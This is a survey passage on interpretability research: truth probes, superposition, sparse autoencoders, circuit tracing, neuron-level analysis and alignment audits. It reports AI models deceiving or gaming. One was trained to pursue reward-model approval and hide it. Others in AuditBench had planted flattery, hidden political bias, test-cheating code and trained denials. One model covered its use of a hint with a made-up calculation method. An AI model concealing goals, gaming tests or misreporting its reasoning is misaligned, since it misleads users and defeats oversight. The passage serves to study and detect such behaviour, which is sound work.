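A probe trained on a language model's activations could reveal lies by detecting whether they encode a statement as true, regardless of what the model writes. But training the probe requires labeled statements. If people provide the labels, the probe may learn to detect what people believe, which doesn't help on questions where the model is right and people are wrong. A later section covers the theoretical side of this problem.

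*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposes a way to do without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, the researchers write two versions, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and record the model's activations for both. They adjust the activations to remove the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so that the probe can't just detect which word was used. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training makes this loss as small as possible:

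loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving both probabilities near 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across several models and sets of questions, the resulting probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when misleading prompts made the models answer wrongly. This is impressive because the method uses no correct answers in training. However, reversing every answer of a perfectly consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged, so other information is needed to determine which end of the scale means "true".

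The reversed probe is only one of many useless probes with a perfect loss, because the loss rewards consistency. For example, a probe that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others, has a loss of exactly zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the same holds for any yes-or-no property of the question. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method often found the added word instead of the answer. When the text included a fictional character's opinion, the method could find that opinion.

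According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their wording, and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. As with the tank photographs, several rules fit the training signal, and the probe learns whichever one is easiest to find.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS, which doesn't use labels, and a probe trained on statements labelled true or false. Neither generalised reliably to simple variations, such as statements containing "not". A probe that works on "Paris is in France" but fails on "Paris is not in France" has probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in plain statements.

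Probes for deception have done better in some newer tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as a model's activations when instructed to be honest or to lie, and tested them on more realistic situations, including one where the model had traded on inside information and concealed it. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. Their best probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses when the threshold was set to falsely flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations. They still consider the probes too unreliable as a defence against deception. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), which tests detectors on seven sets of lies and honest answers, the detectors systematically missed some types of lie, especially where the conversation alone did not reveal whether the model was lying.

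These results are compatible. A probe can work well in new situations that resemble its training data in relevant ways and still fail on a kind of lie missing from that data. An auditor can't infer from high accuracy on several test sets which kinds of lie the probe will miss.

### Planets without gravity

Truth is hard to study partly because researchers have no independent record of what a model has learned about it. Physics offers a cleaner test. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many things other than orbits.

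Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in sequences of planets' positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in the planets' positions.

To test whether a network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A physicist who knows the law needs only a few examples to work out the forces in a solar system, and a network that had learned it should be able to do the same. They did not probe the activations because, they argue, probes may find several descriptions of the world in the same activations and can't show which one the network uses.

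It could not. Given 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers then trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, including these:

| | Formula for the force |
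|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Second sample | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

The second formula doesn't depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found Newton's law for all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to find the law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on a patchwork of rules that worked for particular cases.

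They also applied their approach to Othello, and the results complicate the earlier findings. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves scored 0.703, and one with no previous training scored 0.708. Learning to predict moves had not made the network's answers more consistent across sequences that led to the same board.

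But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, previous training raised a transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 percent, so it had learned something useful about the board. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. Networks trained to output the whole board often made mistakes that still implied the right set of legal moves. Perhaps training on moves leads a network to preserve only as much of the board as it needs to predict them. These results show that a concept a network encodes and uses for one task need not guide what it learns next. They don't refute the probes and edits of Li and Nanda, which concerned how a trained network predicts moves.

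### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure with planets partly on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word with a random initial vector, so the input didn't indicate that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network's vectors for the coordinates, they could explain only about 86 percent of the variance. Without an accurate map, a network can hardly calculate distances or a force that depends on the square of those distances.

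Liu and colleagues therefore trained their own transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed for two sets of quantities:

| Past positions available | Variance explained for forces | Variance explained for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
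| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

With a long history of positions, the network encoded the ellipse most accurately, as if it fitted a curve and continued it. With only two positions, it encoded the force, which it needs to calculate the next step. The data came from the same simulated physics in both cases, and the limit on the network's memory determined which description of the orbits it learned. The network with the longer history also predicted more accurately over many steps, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the network that encoded Kepler's ellipses over the one that encoded Newton's forces.

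This reply explains much, but it does not show that the original network would have learned Newton's law with better inputs. Its simulated systems were simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength, whereas those of Vafa and colleagues had suns of different masses and up to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues also mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

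A linear probe for force could also score very well on a network that never calculates a force. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is roughly its next position, minus twice its current one, plus its previous one, all divided by the square of the time step. A network that encodes the previous and current positions and an accurate prediction of the next therefore contains the components of the force as a weighted sum of these positions, which the probe could find. To determine whether the network uses the force, researchers could edit the encoded force, as in the Othello experiments, and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

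## Splitting large language models into readable parts

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already named. Nobody can list in advance everything a large language model might have learned, so many researchers instead split a model's activity into parts and then try to find out what each part stands for. With a complete list of parts, an auditor could find a shortcut they hadn't suspected.

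### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. To interpret one, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common, but often they find nothing. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it appears to have several unrelated functions.

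In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that made most neurons in language models look uninterpretable. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's project at OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7 percent were interpretable.

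Polysemantic neurons make it harder to check which concept a network learned. Suppose a neuron in an X-ray classifier responds to both tumours and hospital tags, and ablating it changes the diagnosis. The auditor still doesn't know which of the two the diagnosis depended on.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example has two neurons and three concepts. The network gives each concept a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

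A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If several concepts are present, their vectors add up. To read a concept back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the products:

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
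| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference. They are harmless when only one concept is present, because a neuron that replaces negative totals with zero removes them. When A and B occur together, each reads at half strength. When all three concepts occur together, their readings cancel to zero, the same result as for an input that contains none of them.

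The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts are rare. If each occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, then among inputs that contain at least one, about 1 percent contain more than one. If each occurs in half of all inputs, 57 percent do. Interference also shrinks as neurons are added. Two random directions among 10,000 neurons typically interfere by about 0.01 instead of 0.5, which leaves room for far more concepts than neurons. In 2022, researchers found that small networks trained on rare made-up concepts learn such arrangements. This showed that superposition can happen, but not that it made neurons in real models hard to read.

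Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. If a network stores two concepts in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere.

### Sparse autoencoders

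If concepts lie along directions that don't match the neurons, researchers have to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this without labels. It receives the activations x of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The matrix E and the constants b and c turn the activations into a strength for every dictionary item, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. Each column of D is one item's direction, with its length fixed at 1, so Df adds up the items in proportion to their strengths. The first part of the loss penalises an inaccurate copy of x, and the second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The designers choose λ to set the balance between the two parts.

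In the example with three concepts, an input that contains only B gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). With the three concepts as dictionary items, this is 1 × B, a total strength of 1. Items that match the neurons would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, and an extra item for the negative direction. The penalty is therefore lower for the three concepts, as intended.

But the penalty rewards descriptions with a low total strength, and these need not match the concepts. Suppose a network encodes "tank" and "cloud" along two directions at right angles, and someone trains the dictionary on the original tank photographs, where the two always occur together. Two separate items would need a total strength of 2, while a single item halfway between them would need only 1.41, so training would favour an item that means "tank and cloud". An auditor who browsed that dictionary could not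 tell whether the network encoded one property or two. Researchers reduce this problem by training dictionaries for language models on broad collections of text, but it could still happen with concepts that nearly always occur together in that text.

In Anthropic's 2023 study, the median dictionary item scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 on the same scale. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million items on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed its strength at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This gave them good evidence that this one concept was present in the model, and at least some evidence that it could affect the output. But their largest dictionary had items for only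 about 60 percent of London's boroughs, even though the model could name all of them. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### How the dictionaries did in tests

Researchers can test how faithfully a dictionary approximates a single layer's activations by inserting the approximation into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries then available usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. He thought many people outside interpretability research didn't know this, partly because nearly all papers on dictionaries reported the loss on an ordinary scale. A good model gains very little from each extra unit of computation, so a rise in loss from 1.5 to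 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq's figures depend on extrapolating from other models, and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the right curve to extrapolate from is hard to find. Nanda agreed with the general point but still expected dictionaries to be useful.

In March 2025, his team reported a practical test of detecting harmful intent in what users write. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did this almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. Probes that could use only a few dictionary items did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the dictionaries on conversations closed about half of the gap. The team then gave research on dictionaries a lower priority. Dictionaries may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has named, which a probe cannot do, but the test was a fair one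 for a method meant to isolate what a model encodes.

A similar result came from AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods detect a named concept in a model and steer the model towards it. Dictionaries did worse than simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated verses mocking interpretability research, cites this result and criticizes the training of sparse autoencoders as more art than science.

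A more basic worry is that readable items might come from the text and not from the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain scan in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions.) The scrambling test checks heat maps for the same problem. Even a random network turns "Paris" into a different vector from "banana", so a dictionary trained on its activations can contain an item for Paris even though the network has learned nothing about the city. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, which would at least show whether an item depends on what the model learned.

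Dictionary items also have two well-known faults. In a larger dictionary, one item often splits into several narrower ones, so the number of "concepts" depends partly on the size the researchers chose. An item can also miss cases that a narrower item covers. An item for words beginning with L, for example, might have a strength of zero on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate item for lions. An auditor who relied on the L item would wrongly conclude that the model had not encoded the word's first letter.

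Dictionaries can go wrong in many ways, so researchers need a reliable score for comparing them. Studies of image networks in 2026 found that the common scores did not agree with each other or with human judgement, so a dictionary with a better score may not be easier for an auditor to read.

### Circuit tracing

Even a perfect dictionary would only list what a layer encodes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to show how items in different layers work together to produce an answer. Their method, circuit tracing, uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder copies a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what a layer of neurons does to its input, using dictionary items in place of the neurons. The researchers analyse one prompt at a time:

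1. They replace the model's layers of neurons with the transcoder.
2. They record where the model's attention went on this prompt and hold it fixed. They also add correction terms, so that the stand-in gives exactly the model's output on this prompt.
3. With all of this fixed, the effect of one item on a later one is its strength multiplied by a constant, so a program can calculate every effect directly.
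4. They discard the weakest effects, group related items and draw the rest as a graph.
5. They change the strength of some items in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, items for Dallas activated items for Texas, and these joined with items for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas items with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did work out the state on the way to its answer. But the graph also contained a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that a model could have learned simply because the two names often appear together.

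The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method holds attention fixed, so a graph cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The correction terms also absorb the transcoder's errors, and no one can read them. Without corrections, the best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the model only about half the time.

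### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had turned to dictionaries because they thought circuits made of neurons would be too large to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model had to match a verb to its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". A model that used the nearest noun, "managers", as a shortcut would wrongly choose "do".

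They scored a circuit on two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is set to its average activation. Completeness is the share that remains when the neurons in the circuit are set to their averages instead, so a good circuit scores close to 0. For example, suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points and has no preference when all its neurons are set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6 points and the rest of the model alone gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

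Two changes made circuits of neurons as small as circuits of dictionary items. In a transformer, a matrix at the end of each layer of neurons mixes their activations into one vector, and earlier comparisons had used the numbers in that vector. Using the activations before they are mixed made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference in size. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment on cities, states and capitals. Small sets of neurons carried out single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

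This approach uses the model's own neurons, so it needs no transcoder and has no unreadable terms to correct a transcoder's errors. The circuit's completeness is also evidence against a second mechanism outside it, which would have preserved some of the preference. But the sentences all followed four templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each, so the result can't rule out a different mechanism for other sentences. A small circuit may also be unreadable, for example if it consists of 200 neurons that no one can describe.

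### Was superposition a misreading?

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that most neurons can be described. He helped establish the older view, and his essay re-examines the evidence for it. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that they share. The best-known circuit offered as an example of superposition, also in InceptionV1, seemed to spread a car concept over several dog neurons. Cammarata points out that if the network were storing a car there, one would expect a later neuron to read the combination, and none does. He also says he never saw a second example of such a circuit.

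He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he counts 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version's last layer as easily interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds. They did not combine unrelated things in the same neuron, although superposition predicts that a network will do so when it runs out of neurons. This is his strongest evidence, though it comes from an image classifier, and he and his colleagues decided what counted as interpretable.

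In language models, he counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. He included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

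He explains the offshoots by saying that neurons grow like branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This makes the mixture understandable, but it also shows why the 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds for checking whether a network learned the intended concept. A shortcut goes along with that concept, so it may well look like a related offshoot. One neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for steam engines and other voyages. By the same standard, a neuron for wolves that also responded a little to snow could count as having one main job.

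### Measurements on more models

Goodfire published a more technical companion paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each word. When they deleted the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

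Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its activations. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions a particular neuron's topic, such as Colorado. In a harder test, they deleted a neuron's strong activations and replaced them with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired in this way. The harder test gives better evidence, because a description can pass only if it captures how strongly the neuron responds where the model relies on it.

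Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the deletion test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per word to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share of neurons fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, though by much less in some. So even if each neuron becomes easier to describe in larger models, the explanation of a single prediction may get longer. For the model Goodfire used, the share kept was about 18 percent rather than 7.8 once the count included an always-active expert that Goodfire had left untouched. The study did not test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job.

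In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what activates it. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that translates internal vectors into words. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It contributes "John" in both cases, so it is doing one job, though the two topics seem unrelated. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

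Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measures something different from Cammarata's estimate, so the two can't be compared directly. A neuron that contributes one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another might well count as polysemantic, but it would never count as contributing both at once. They also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, but that most of these represent something related to the fact.

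Older evidence from AlexNet, an early image classifier, counts against treating neurons as the natural parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata would presumably answer that early designs had messier layers. That may be right, but then his conclusion has to be checked for each design.

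### The objections of Potts, Hilton and Nanda

Cammarata's essay attracted a great deal of attention, and some people called it a major event in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes much cooler responses from critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations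 of neurons matter.

Later measurements support parts of the essay, which somewhat weakens Potts's objection. Hilton's is harder to answer. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Hilton's organisation counts a network as understood only when people can predict its accuracy from its weights, and by that standard it has not managed to explain a network with 432 parameters. A researcher could correctly label every neuron in a large model and still be unable to make that prediction.

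The tank example shows why. Suppose a network has one neuron that is 1 when there is a tank and another that is 1 when there is cloud, and we have labelled both correctly. If the network answers "tank" when their sum is more than 1.5, it does so only when tank and cloud appear together. If the threshold is 0.5, either is enough. The two networks have the same readable neurons and differ only in how the next step combines them. With two neurons, an engineer can look at the threshold or try all four cases. With 286,000 neurons active on a single word, there are about 41 billion pairs, and larger combinations may also matter.

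Naming the parts is therefore mainly evidence that they are present in the model. Evidence that the model uses a part requires knowing what later layers do with it, and interventions can supply that evidence for one part at a time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary report that a dictionary item's connections to later layers predict whether changing the item will steer the model's behaviour, which suggests that its label alone is not enough to tell.

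The few percent that remain unexplained matter more than the average for ruling out an unintended concept. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 percent that Cammarata does not yet understand are about 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues deleted leave a similar gap. Deleting them hardly changes the average loss, but deleting a shortcut that matters on one prompt in 10,000 would hardly change it either. The M-of-N rules missed some of their networks' mistakes because the method that produced them deleted weak connections in much the same way.

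The researchers' choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still predict what neurons do on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, or on prompts designed to get round its safety training. A model is most likely to do something its designers didn't intend on inputs like these. This can be tested, and accurate predictions on them would be much stronger evidence than another high score on ordinary text.

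### Narrower aims

Google DeepMind's team had by then given up full reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues describe a year-long move towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. To tell whether a method works, they now look for a proxy task, a measurable test that stands in for the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and recommend designing something new only after these have failed.

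*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a case in which Anthropic researchers wanted to influence whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested. Adding a simple direction to the model's activations worked better than more complicated methods.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text, without any training. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods. These results are useful to someone without labelled examples, whether or not superposition exists.

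Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote full decomposition, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that models have already misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know why. Finding the cause of a known action is a much smaller task than showing that a model contains no unintended mechanism.

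## Audits of language models for hidden goals

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Anthropic audits its commercial models before releasing them, and its investigators can examine a model's activations as well as its answers. They can't tell how much they miss, because nobody knows what a commercial model has really learned. To find out how well the methods work, researchers also audit model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault. The organisers of such an audit know what the fault is, but it is artificial.

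### The auditing game

Companies often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The designers want helpful answers and use the score as a stand-in for helpfulness. A language model that learned to aim for the score itself would have learned a shortcut. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

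*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the training. In the first stage, the model's training text included invented documents about a fictional study attributed to Oxford researchers. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the organisers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. The model also acted on preferences left out of this stage, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

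Three of the four teams found the model's hidden goal. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing the goal, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked the weights and data, and because the other three had both, the result doesn't show how much each helped.

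Later work with AI agents as auditors suggests that the training data mattered more than the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded on this model when the autoencoder's own training text included the invented documents, and failed when it didn't. The autoencoder may have done little more than help the agents search that text.

### AuditBench

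Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can use them to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 models, all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, which include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

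The researchers made four models for each behaviour. They trained the behaviour into them using either 3,000 sample conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained each one to deny it, using one of two methods. The milder method used examples of good denials, and the stricter one also penalised disclosures.

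An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one other tool as well. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
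| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. In the first, text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In the second, it writes the user's side of the conversation. In the third, prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer. These methods helped only when another model generated many varied prompts. On its own, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

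Five tools used the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and after the stricter training they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

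A tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder found items related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. For one version of that model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose items for regulation and criticism of government led the agent to the right questions. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with text completion and generated prompts, so looking inside the model wasn't necessary.

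The scoring is lenient because it doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, someone has to investigate each suspicion, so a tool that raises false ones wastes time. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misconduct they had never been trained in, and the agent then followed these false leads.

### Descriptions in plain language

Part of the agent's difficulty was that a dictionary item or a probe still needs interpretation. Several newer tools produce sentences instead. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a system that answers questions about Llama 3.1 8B. Its first part, the encoder, takes the activations a at one position in the text and reduces them to a few concepts from a learned list of 32,768:

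a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

The matrix W₁ and the constants b give every concept a score, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector. The second part, the decoder, is a copy of Llama with some extra trained weights. It receives a′ and a question in plain English.

The researchers first trained both parts on web pages. The encoder processed Llama's activations on one stretch of text, and the decoder had to predict the next stretch. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about its users, such as whether they were married. Because the encoder never receives the question, it can't tailor its concepts to a convenient answer. A person can also look up which concepts the decoder based an answer on.

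In one test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers that it could not produce unaided, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to describe a made-up method of calculation. The decoder's answers revealed the hint far more often. They did so most reliably when the researchers bypassed the list of concepts and gave the decoder the raw activations, but then nobody could look up what an answer was based on.

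The list can also give weaker support than it seems to. When Llama refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A law-related concept was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But the description of that concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active on many prompts unrelated to liability. A second example is more convincing. When Llama wrongly answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of cases. Earlier researchers had found that neurons for dates contributed to this error and that suppressing them corrected it.

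A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduce, needs no question. It works like a sparse autoencoder with written text in place of dictionary items. One language model turns a vector of activations h into a description z of a few paragraphs, and a second model R tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

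loss = |h − R(z)|²

The rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals. The reconstruction loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions and translating them into French made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

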